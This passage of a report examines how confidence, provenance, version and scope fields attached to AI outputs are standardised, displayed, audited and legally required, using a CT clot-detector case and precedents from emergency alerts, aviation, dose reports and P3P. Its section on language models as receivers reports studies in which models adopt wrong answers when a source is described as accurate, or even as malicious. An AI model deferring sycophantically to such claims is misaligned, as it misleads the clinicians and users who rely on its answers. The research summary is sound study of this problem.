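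It's debatable whether "tested on adults" counts as a modifier. HL7 describes modifiers as information that typically qualifies or negates an element's main meaning. The age range arguably qualifies a finding about a 16-year-old, but it makes no difference to a finding about a 50-year-old. A better design would put the range in an ordinary extension on every result and add a modifier, "patient outside tested range", only where it applies. If 40 of 2,000 patients were under 18, older systems would then stop on 40 results instead of 2,000. The drawback is that the sender has to know the patient's age.

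### Why senders avoid strict fields

HL7 advises implementers to avoid modifier extensions where possible, because it expects them to "significantly limit" other systems' ability to process the data. For example, HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG* applies the modifier rule to software that copies FHIR records into OMOP, a common format for medical research. If that software rejected results like the 16-year-old's because of their modifiers, researchers studying the detector would lack data on the patients it was least tested on.

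Certificate issuers have faced the same problem. RFC 5280 requires the extension that limits domains to be critical, but some widely used software didn't support it and would have rejected the certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for website certificates, therefore allowed issuers to mark the extension non-critical. Newer software could then enforce the limit while older software ignored it.

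AI vendors would also have a commercial reason to avoid strict fields. If one vendor flags out-of-range patients and a competitor doesn't, the first vendor's results will cause more errors in older hospital systems. Its product could then look less reliable, even though the vendor discloses more about its limits.

### Certainty codes in emergency alerts

In two other fields, senders already have to state how good their data is, and receiving systems act on the answer. One is public warning. The Common Alerting Protocol, published by the standards body OASIS, is a format for alerts about storms, fires and other dangers. Version 1.2 requires a certainty code wherever an alert describes an event:

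| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Observed | The event has happened or is under way |
| Likely | The probability is above about 50% |
| Possible | The probability is about 50% or less |
| Unlikely | The probability is close to zero |
| Unknown | The sender doesn't know |

The US Federal Communications Commission's rules for wireless alerts make delivery depend on these codes. A message can reach phones as an "imminent threat" alert only if its certainty is Observed or Likely and its urgency and severity meet minimum values.

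Only approved authorities can send these alerts, through a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The gateway can check who sent a message and whether its codes meet the threshold, but not whether the danger is real. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming missile. The warning met the threshold, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

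Tornado warnings suggest that a fixed threshold can also encourage senders to inflate their codes. The National Weather Service sends its tornado warnings to phones, so each one must carry a certainty code that means a probability above about 50%. Yet roughly 70% of tornado warnings have been false alarms, in which nobody confirmed a tornado in the warned area. The code is too high if it refers to a tornado, though it may refer to dangerous conditions, in which case the problem is a poorly defined event. Forecasters still have good reason to send the warning, because a 30% chance of a tornado in the next half hour is worth an alert, but a sender who thinks the threshold is too strict can get around it only by overstating the certainty.

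### Accuracy codes in aircraft broadcasts

The other precedent is ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, usually from GPS. Each aircraft also broadcasts codes for how far a receiver can trust that position. US aviation regulations set minimum values for aircraft in much of the country's busiest airspace:

| Code | What it describes | Range | US minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
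| Position accuracy (NACp) | The distance within which the position is correct 95% of the time | 0 to 11 | 8, or less than 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) |
| Integrity (NIC) | The radius of a circle that should contain the aircraft | 0 to 11 | 7, or less than 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) |
| Source integrity (SIL) | The chance that the aircraft is outside that circle without any warning | 0 to 3 | 3, or at most 1 in 10 million |

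Together, the codes express confidence in terms of a defined event and a defined error. Air traffic systems can use them to decide whether a position is good enough for keeping aircraft apart.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) monitors the broadcasts, and owners can request a report on their own aircraft. The FAA also sets standards for the equipment, which matters because SIL is normally a fixed setting rather than something the unit measures in flight. NavWorx sold units whose GPS receiver didn't meet the FAA's requirements. The units at first broadcast a SIL of 0, but a software update raised it to 3 even though the receiver was the same. In 2017 the FAA ordered owners to remove, disable or modify the affected units.

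Equipment that is working as designed can also broadcast a wrong code. If someone transmits fake GPS signals, a receiver may calculate a false position and report high accuracy for it.

### Whether AI outputs fit the pattern

Both systems have a small set of codes, an action that depends on the code, and a sender that the authorities can hold responsible. The clot detector could have all three. Its codes could include "inside tested range" and "outside tested range", the sorting program could send results with the second code to a person, and the model identity field would name the maker.

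Checking whether the detector's confidence values are calibrated would take longer than checking an aircraft's broadcasts, which ground stations can observe continuously. A hospital would first have to collect many radiologists' readings, but it could complete the check within months if it scans enough patients.

A language model's summary of a patient's history fits the pattern less well. It may contain 20 claims, some of them matters of judgement, so it's unclear what a single certainty code would refer to. The model's provider, the company that wrote the prompt and the hospital that supplied the records could also blame one another for an error.

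### Language models as receivers

The rules above assume the receiver is ordinary software, which a programmer can instruct to compare an age with a range. When the receiver is a language model, the fields are just more text in its input, and nothing guarantees they will affect its answer correctly.

Language models respond to information about sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right and said the claim's source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

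A result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, although it came with no evidence or confidence. An agent that receives a bare "Embolism: yes" may therefore trust it too readily. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests one explanation. Code tools produce error messages when they fail, but a search tool typically returns results whether or not they answer the question, and agents treat having searched as a reason for confidence. The clot detector resembles the search tool because it gives an answer even for a patient it was never tested on.

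A hospital wouldn't solve the problem by choosing the model least likely to accept a false claim, because that model might also ignore good evidence. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, half the suggestions were correct and the models had started with the wrong answer. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%.

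Merely naming a source can affect which information a model accepts. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models preferred information with a named source when facts conflicted. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) found that a bare, unverified claim about a source's answer could overturn a correct one. A false provenance field could therefore do more damage than an empty one.

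### Do models give the numbers the right weight?

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models' reactions with the reaction that probability theory recommends. Suppose that a source answers four-choice questions correctly with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. Its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by:

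3r ÷ (1 − r)

A source that is right 25% of the time is guessing. The formula gives it a multiplier of 1, so its suggestion should change nothing. At 95% the multiplier is 57, and at 5% it is about 0.16, which makes the suggested answer less likely.

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore increase the multiplier about 360-fold, but the average increase was about 4-fold for Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5-fold for Gemma 4-E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as 0% accurate, and moved slightly towards it when the source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

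These are very small models, and larger ones may weigh the numbers better. Shapira and colleagues showed that frontier models respond in the right direction, but that doesn't establish that they respond by the right amount.

Plain words worked better than numbers at steering the models away from an answer. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* a particular option, both models favored that option less, and Qwen's odds for it fell about 22-fold. So it may help to send an agent the words "do not rely on this result for patients under 18" along with the tested age range. But a general warning isn't enough, since warnings to distrust a quoted passage reduced its influence on both models without removing it.

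### Confidence and provenance attached to documents

A stated accuracy is hard to miss when it's in the same sentence as the claim, but in practice an agent might receive dozens of records with several fields each. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two smaller open models. They gave the models short facts with validity dates, confidence scores, notes of conflicts between sources, and provenance.

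The confidence scores made no measurable difference to accuracy. Inverting every score, so that the most reliable facts had the lowest confidence, didn't change accuracy either. GPT-4.1-mini mentioned the scores in 14% of its written reasoning. Telling it to use the metadata raised this to 70%, but its answers got worse, with accuracy on questions about dates falling by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

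For example, when asked which team the American football player Peyton Manning played for as of 2012, the model wrongly chose the Colts, from a record with a confidence of 0.9 that was valid from 2010. The right answer, the Broncos, was in a record with lower confidence that was valid from 2012. The model had followed the confidence score and overlooked the validity dates. An agent could make the same mistake with the CT result by accepting the 87% and overlooking the age range.

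The validity dates were the most useful field. Adding them improved accuracy on one set of date questions by 0.22 but slightly reduced it on a second set that required reading longer passages. Checking an age against a range is similar to checking a date, so models might handle scope better than confidence, though the experiment didn't test this.

The models almost never mentioned provenance, even when told to cite it. Yet adding it improved accuracy a little on questions that required several steps, so a field can affect an answer without appearing in the model's explanation. A field can also change how a model rates an answer without changing what the model does with it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), telling a model that it had written an answer itself raised its rating of the answer's reliability by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but the model corrected every wrong answer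 regardless of the stated author. A hospital testing an agent should therefore measure what the agent does with a low-confidence result, since its comments about the result could be misleading.

### Training models to use confidence

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how an agent's uncertain choice can look certain once it becomes a tool call or database field. Passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tested. They argue that a single number isn't enough because it doesn't show where the doubt comes from, and they propose passing on part of the first model's internal state. Such a signal would be hard to standardize across companies, and hospital staff couldn't read it in a log.

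Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, kept the single number and trained the models to use it. One agent answered part of a question and passed its answer, evidence and probability of being correct to a second agent. The second agent learned to search more when the probability was low. The researchers then changed only the probability, with these effects on the final answers:

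| Probability the second agent received | Accuracy on research questions | Accuracy when reviewing maths answers |
|---|---|---|
| The real one | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| None | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random one | 49.3% | 73.1% |

The maths results show a danger of teaching a model to rely on confidence. The second agent could check the maths itself and did almost as well without the probability, but it did worse when given a random one. Poor calibration can do similar harm. In a version with two reporting agents, removing the calibration step from the second agent's training reduced accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% for a system that passed on no confidence.

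Few hospitals could retrain a hosted model in this way. A simpler option is to have ordinary software check the fields, including the tested age range, before the language model receives the result.

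## Showing the fields to people

Some results still go to a person after software has checked the fields. Suppose the doctor's screen in the CT case now shows "embolism: yes, 87%, version 3.2, tested on adults". The extra facts could change how much the doctor trusts the detector, how often the doctor follows it, and how often the final decision is right. Measuring one of these effects doesn't establish the other two.

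### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. A doctor can distrust a detector and still follow its output because the ward is busy.

Researchers can measure reliance on AI by recording each person's answer before and after they see the AI's output. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants looked at joint X-rays, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence score and a heatmap over the image, and gave a final answer. Comparing the two answers separates people who already agreed with the AI from people who switched, and shows whether switching made them right or wrong. But answering first may make people more careful than they would be at a workstation that shows the AI's result immediately.

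A low AI confidence score seems to affect clinical decisions more than a high one. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, a low score made participants trust the AI less, agree with it less often and spend longer on the diagnosis. A high score had no significant effect on trust or agreement, but it slightly reduced accuracy (regression coefficient −0.015). The paper suggests that accuracy fell because participants relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time. That explanation is shaky, because heavier reliance should also have increased agreement.

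Showing uncertainty can also increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose more among trainee doctors, from 2.8 to 3.7. Faster review is useful only if physicians still catch the bad outlines, which trust ratings and review times don't measure.

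In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), general warnings about risk lowered trust on every measure among members of the public who use language models for health information. But people who saw the warnings were no more confident about when to use a language model, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.97 for people who saw none. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help readers choose which answers to check.

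### When a confidence number improves a decision

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real reliability without making their decisions more accurate. A score differs from one answer to the next, so it should be able to help people decide which answers to trust, but they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

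An invented example shows why this matters. A detector reads 100 scans, 60 of them with 95% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence, and both figures are calibrated. It is right on 57 of the first group and 24 of the second, or 81 in all. A doctor accepts the high-confidence results and replaces the other 40 with their own reading:

| How often the doctor is right on those 40 scans | Correct answers out of 100 |
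|---|---|
| 50% | 77 |
| 60% | 81 |
| 75% | 87 |

The number helps only the doctor who can beat the detector on the scans it finds difficult. That doctor probably knows something the detector doesn't, such as that the patient has a swollen leg or had a clear scan last week. Without such knowledge, the best policy is to accept every answer, and the number can't improve on that. (It can still help with choices other than yes or no, such as whether to order another test.)

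A direct test would give doctors the same cases with and without the AI, and with and without the patient's history. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) includes 33 radiologists who worked under all four conditions. But its main measure averages the results with and without the history, so it doesn't isolate what the history adds.

Poor calibration can make a helpful confidence score harmful. Suppose the detector is underconfident, and its "60%" results are right 85% of the time. Accepting every result would give 91 correct answers, but the doctor who is right 75% of the time would still reread those 40 scans and end up with 87. If the detector is overconfident, and its "95%" results are right only 80% of the time, the doctor accepts 12 wrong answers from that group instead of 3.

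Language models can mislead readers even without showing a confidence score. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which people who saw a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. It also describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support.

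People also ignore good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants a difficult task and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answer. It stayed about the same (48.8%) when they then saw an explanation, although their confidence had gone up. If the AI performed as well as usual, accepting all its answers would have given about 76%. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat. Still, a display designed only to make people more sceptical would have made this group less accurate.

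### Choosing a display

A hospital that wants to show the detector's confidence has several options:

| Display | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number ("87%") | The doctor can compare it with a treatment threshold | A raw score looks like a probability |
| Words ("high confidence") | Quick to read | Results just above and below a cut-off look very different |
| Colour or highlighting | Can show which part of the output is doubtful | Needs a key, and unmarked parts may look verified |
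| Hiding low-confidence results | Fewer false alarms | Hides some real findings |
| Details behind a click | Keeps the screen clear | Few people may click |

Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for the whole answer, and at an intermediate level it calls relations. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. The other two displays made people less confident in their own final answers.

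People who saw the relation-level display also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the uncertainty it marked as a substitute for checking. This would be a serious problem when a language model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because the display would mark nothing for the reader to check.

Hiding low-confidence results can be dangerous even when the confidence values are accurate. If the detector marks 20 possible clots with a calibrated confidence of 30% each, a display that hides them removes about 14 false alarms and 6 real clots. In the earlier example, where a missed clot was 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review, anything above about 5% needed urgent review. A cut-off chosen to keep the screen tidy could therefore be far too high to be safe for the patient. The display should at least show the doctor how many results it has hidden.

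### Labels on AI-generated media

The field most likely to be displayed with a picture or an article is a label saying that AI made it. The first obstacle is that people may not notice the label. Experiments usually show it to participants directly, but the YouTube label in the *Washington Post* test was in a description that viewers had to open.

The wording of a label affects how people interpret it. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier research found that people correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A site that labeled a holiday photo "Manipulated" because AI had removed a tree would suggest to viewers that the photographer meant to deceive them.

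Labelling text as AI-generated has had mixed effects on whether people believe it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults read an article, which was labelled as AI-generated for half of them and unlabelled for the rest. The label lowered how accurate people thought the article was but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. The label made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was. These findings are compatible, since readers may rate an article as less accurate and still find its argument convincing.

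With images, a label can also affect posts that don't have one. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment with these results:

| | Labelled AI image | Human-made image, no label |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | People believed it less | People believed it more |
| True claim | People doubted it more | No effect given |

Only the top-left result is what a site would want. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it describes only how someone made the picture. A newspaper could lose credibility by labeling an AI illustration of a real flood, while someone who puts a false caption on an old flood photo could seem more credible. Some earlier experiments couldn't have detected this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* notes that one of them showed people only misleading AI images.

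Whether labels reduce false belief overall depends on the mix of posts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a label cuts belief in a false claim by 20 percentage points and the lack of a label raises belief in other false claims by 5 points. If a reader sees 100 false claims and 30 have labelled AI images, the labels prevent about 6 false beliefs and add 3.5. If only 10 have labelled images, the labels prevent 2 and add 4.5. The second mix may be closer to real feeds, because platforms miss many AI images and people can mislead with ordinary photos.

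A label could warn of possible harm instead. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which labels about AI origin and about the potential to mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. Origin labels alone did little to discourage people from engaging with the posts, and labels that mentioned harm were better suited to discouraging sharing. But a provenance record can't supply a harm label, because somebody has to judge the claim, which is much slower than reading a code for the source from a file.

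### How often clinicians open model information

Since January 2025, a US rule has required certified health record software to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its intended population and known risks. The rule covers tools that learn from example data to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). When the government's health IT office proposed dropping the requirement, it said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one of these entries, as quoted in a letter opposing the change (California Department of Justice, 2026).

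Nobody seems to have published a log of how often clinicians open model cards, so there is no evidence of heavy use either. The letter cites a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. But CHAI's members include health systems and technology companies with a stake in the subject, and people often call information important without reading it. California's stronger evidence is its own inquiry, in which many hospitals said they generally lacked insight into how vendors built their models.

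The closest usage logs cover other information in record systems. *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement* found that clinicians at a large academic hospital viewed only 1% of the genetic test results that a research project had added to patients' records. The clinicians hadn't asked for those tests, just as the doctor in the CT case didn't ask for a model card.

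A model card, unlike a test result, is the same for every patient. If ten doctors each read the detector's card once and then handle 1,000 results between them, the log will show one opening per 100 results, even though every doctor has read the card. A useful log would therefore record the share of doctors who have opened the current edition, as well as openings per result.

Placement probably matters too. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital system that put a model's score in a summary report on each patient. Staff opened these reports 3,374 times in three weeks, about 160 times a day. They may have opened the reports for other information and ignored the score, but they didn't have to search for it.

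The card's contents also need to suit the reader. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. A vendor's engineers may therefore write a card that leaves out what clinicians most want to know.

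Two proposals are closer to what the clinicians wanted. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a "Model Facts" label, a single page on when and how to use a model's output, and when not to. In comments to the US government, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) asked for a standard list covering a system's role, users, patient population, exclusions and known failures. For the 16-year-old's scan, the most useful part of either would be one line beside the result, such as "Not tested on patients under 18. Ask a radiologist to check." The rest could go behind a link.

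### Warnings that people stop reading

That line might work well the first time a doctor sees it and poorly the hundredth time. Short experiments can't easily measure this. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* is a large study for its field, with 227 radiologists and 314,400 recorded probabilities. But each reading of a case produced 15 probabilities, so the average radiologist made only about 92 readings, perhaps a day or two of ordinary chest X-ray work.

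Clinicians already override many drug-safety alerts in record systems, with published rates commonly running from about half to more than 90%. Many of these overrides are correct, for instance when the patient has taken the flagged combination safely for years, so the rate doesn't measure mistakes. But any new warning will be shown to doctors who have learned to click past warnings.

Calibrated confidence can make this problem worse. Suppose the hospital displays a warning on every result with a confidence below 90%. If 600 of 2,000 scans get a warning and their average confidence is 85%, about 510 of those 600 results will be correct. Although the warnings are accurate, the doctor learns from them that results with a warning are usually fine. Participants in an experiment with 20 cases, where half of the AI's answers are wrong, would have a much better reason to pay attention.

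The hospital could reserve warnings for cases where the doctor should do something different. The warning "Patient outside tested range" would then appear on only 40 of the 2,000 scans in the earlier example. The hospital would also need to give the doctor someone to call. Mingels and Penders found that clinicians had limited legal, organizational and structural support for responding to uncertainty or errors, a difficulty that participants in laboratory studies don't face when they click "disagree".

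Records of real use also have gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that conversations with language models show what users say next, but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. A hospital can do somewhat better by logging when a warning appeared, how long it stayed open, what the doctor did and what the diagnosis turned out to be. If doctors close a warning within a second nearly every time, the hospital should probably change or remove it.

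### What unread fields are still good for

The government's case for dropping the US requirement was partly that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues that the main readers were always a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, rather than clinicians. These teams use the information to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with what the vendor promised.

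This argument seems right, because most of that work doesn't depend on anyone reading the fields at the bedside. Staff can trace results from a faulty version even if no doctor has ever looked at the version number. They can also check the detector's calibration. Suppose 200 results had a confidence of about 87%, but only 150 of them (75%) proved right. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large across 200 results, so the hospital would have good reason to investigate.

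Monitoring depends on keeping the AI's original answer as well as the final decision. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinical review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Nobody could have calculated that from records of the final decisions alone.

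Outsiders can also use the documents. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* compared the user documentation for 12 models from Epic, a maker of record software, with published reporting guidelines. Coded fields would let software do more of this work. *SMART*, a proposed model card template, describes a model's population using standard medical codes. Its example is a model for adults aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A program could use such a card to count how many of last month's results were for patients outside that population.

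If nobody reads a field, nobody notices when it is wrong. If an upgrade installs version 3.3 but the version field is still set to "3.2", the error could last until a recall, when staff would search for the wrong patients. A hospital that keeps fields mainly for audit should check a sample regularly, for example by comparing the version recorded in 50 recent results with the version that was running at the time.

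## Making the fields compulsory through law, payment and certification

A hospital can audit a version number only if the detector's maker sends one, and the standards leave most of the useful fields optional. Governments, buyers and professional bodies can still make these fields compulsory even when a standard does not. This has happened before with X-ray dose reports and website privacy codes, though the two cases turned out very differently.

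### X-ray dose reports and Medicare payments

CT scanners expose patients to X-rays, and DICOM has a structured report that records the dose from each scan. In 2013 the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which publishes DICOM, issued an equipment standard for CT scanners called XR-29. Skoufalos lists four features that a scanner needs:

- a DICOM dose report at the end of each scan
- a check before the scan that alerts staff if the estimated dose is too high
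- automatic control of the exposure
- separate preset protocols for adults and children

XR-29 was voluntary until Congress tied Medicare payments to it in 2014. Under instructions from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, providers received 5% less in 2016 and 15% less from 2017 for scans on equipment missing any of the four features. The cut applies to the technical component, the part of the fee that pays for running the scanner, and Radiology Today (2016) notes that it covers only outpatient scans. Providers have to declare non-compliant equipment themselves by adding a code to each claim.

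Suppose, using invented figures, that Medicare pays an imaging centre a technical component of $150 for each of 3,000 scans a year. The 5% cut costs the centre $22,500 a year and the 15% cut $67,500. A $60,000 upgrade would pay for itself in almost three years under the 5% cut and in less than one under the 15% cut.

In an August 2015 survey of imaging managers, 56% said they did not yet comply and 36% expected to miss the January deadline (Freiherr, 2015, *Two Reasons Why CT Providers Shouldn’t Panic About XR-29*). About a fifth of respondents therefore planned to comply within roughly four months, although some might have upgraded anyway. 24x7 Magazine reported an estimate that up to a third of outpatient CT machines might need replacing. Both figures date from before the cut, so they don't show how many sites actually changed.

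The payment rule had advantages that a rule on AI confidence would lack. DICOM's dose report already existed, so Congress didn't have to wait for a format, whereas IHE's imaging committee answered "Don't know" when asked how algorithms should encode confidence. The scanner also calculates the dose itself, and a physicist can check the calculation with a test object.

The rule also covers only the equipment, so a hospital could own a compliant scanner, delete every dose report and still receive full payment. Since July 2012, a separate California law has required users to record the dose of every CT study on scanners that can record it, which is closer to what a hospital would want for AI results.

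### Privacy codes that browsers rewarded for being wrong

P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences), a web standard published in 2002, let sites describe their privacy practices in code. A site could send a string of short codes, called a *compact policy*, with each cookie (the small file that lets a site recognize a returning browser). For example, the code TEL meant that the site used the data for telemarketing.

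Microsoft gave sites a strong reason to send these codes. By default, versions 6 to 8 of its Internet Explorer browser rejected third-party cookies, such as those from advertisers, if they came without a compact policy. It also rejected them if the policy showed that the sender collected identifiable data without offering users a choice.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). They counted only errors that software could detect, namely invalid, missing or contradictory codes. The share of misleading policies was probably higher, because a policy with no such errors can still be false.

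Internet Explorer encouraged these errors because it looked only for combinations of codes that it considered unsatisfactory. It ignored codes it didn't recognize and didn't check whether required ones were missing. A site that honestly declared an unpopular practice could therefore lose its cookies, while a site that sent nonsense kept them. The browser's default settings let through 98% of the invalid policies, including the first three in this table:

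| Compact policy | Who sent it | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `AMZN` | Amazon | It isn't a P3P code |
| `DSP LAW` | Facebook | It covers privacy disputes but not what data the site collects |
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 sites in the sample | It omits what data the site collects and how long it keeps it |
| `NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM` | 4,360 sites in the sample | Nothing that software could detect |

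Microsoft's support site had recommended the third policy to get around a cookie-blocking problem. The fourth came from a blog post on getting cookies past the browser's filter. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites that used the fourth policy. They found a written privacy policy at only 15, and none of those matched the code.

Certification made no visible difference. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals, had certified 391 sites that sent compact policies, and 134 of them (34.3%) had errors, compared with 33.7% of the whole sample. The threat of legal action did not help much either. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had taken no action over a deceptive one.

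A compulsory confidence field could be misused in the same way. If hospital archives rejected every result without a number between 0 and 1, a maker with no calibrated score could send 0.99 every time. Stricter checks would solve only part of the problem. Leon and colleagues expected sites to fix detectable errors if the browser penalized them, but warned that harder-to-detect errors might then become more common.

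### The law in December 2026

Four sets of rules come closest to requiring the facts in this report's CT case and flood picture:

| Rule | Who has to act | Facts required | Attached to every output? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), from 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Yes, with exceptions | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
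| California AI Transparency Act, from 2 August 2026 | Makers of public generative AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Maker, system name and version, time, unique identifier | Yes, for images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| China's labelling measures, from 1 September 2025 | Services that generate content, and platforms that distribute it | AI origin, provider, content number | Yes, in the file's metadata | Set by other laws |
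| US rule on source attributes, from 1 January 2025 | Developers of certified health record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | No, only in the product's documentation | Possible loss of certification |

None of these four rules requires a confidence value for an individual output. Only California's attaches a version number to the output. The US rule was the only one to require a statement of scope, and the government decided in October 2026 to drop it.

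### The European Union's mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world if people use the system's output in the EU. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission had proposed a six-month delay and the European Parliament three months, according to the law firm William Fry, and they settled on four. That extension has now ended. The law firm Faegre Drinker gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

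The required mark shows only that AI was involved. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish that the content is accurate, lawful or original. It resembles FHIR's AIAST label, but a company can be fined for leaving out the required mark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* supplies the technical detail. The code is voluntary, but signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to persuade national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

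The code has requirement levels much like those of a technical standard. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that "will" marks a mandatory measure, "encouraged" a recommended one and "may" an optional one. According to IPTC, the measures include the following:

- Signatories *will* record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, in signed metadata with a time stamp.
- They *will* keep existing marks on content that their systems take in and transform, as far as this is technically feasible.
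- They are *encouraged* to add further information about the content's origin.

The flood picture must therefore carry the fact that AI made it, but it need not carry the model's name and version. The code also calls for an invisible watermark on most content. DLA Piper (2026) explains that no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements, and the watermark may survive if the first mark fails. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection tools work together, so that a newspaper doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

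The law is weakest after the picture leaves the generator. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 only encourage platforms and content management systems that are not themselves providers or deployers of AI to preserve marks. A site that strips the flood picture's record therefore may not breach Article 50. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) specified that they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

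The guidelines would treat the outputs in the CT case unevenly:

- **The score of 0.87** would probably need no mark, because short sequences of numbers are outside the rule.
- **A box drawn around the clot** may be exempt as technical processing of a medical image, going by RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*.
- **A language model's summary** could need a mark, because summarizing text goes beyond standard editing. There is an exemption for strictly technical outputs that stay within a defined professional group, but Ropes & Gray warn that it ends if the output goes further. A hospital that sent the summary to the patient could not rely on it.

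The law could therefore require a mark on the summary but not on the finding that the summary repeats. This fits the main aim of Article 50, which is to stop people from mistaking AI content for human work. But it does little for a doctor who already knows that software read the scan and wants to know whether to believe the finding.

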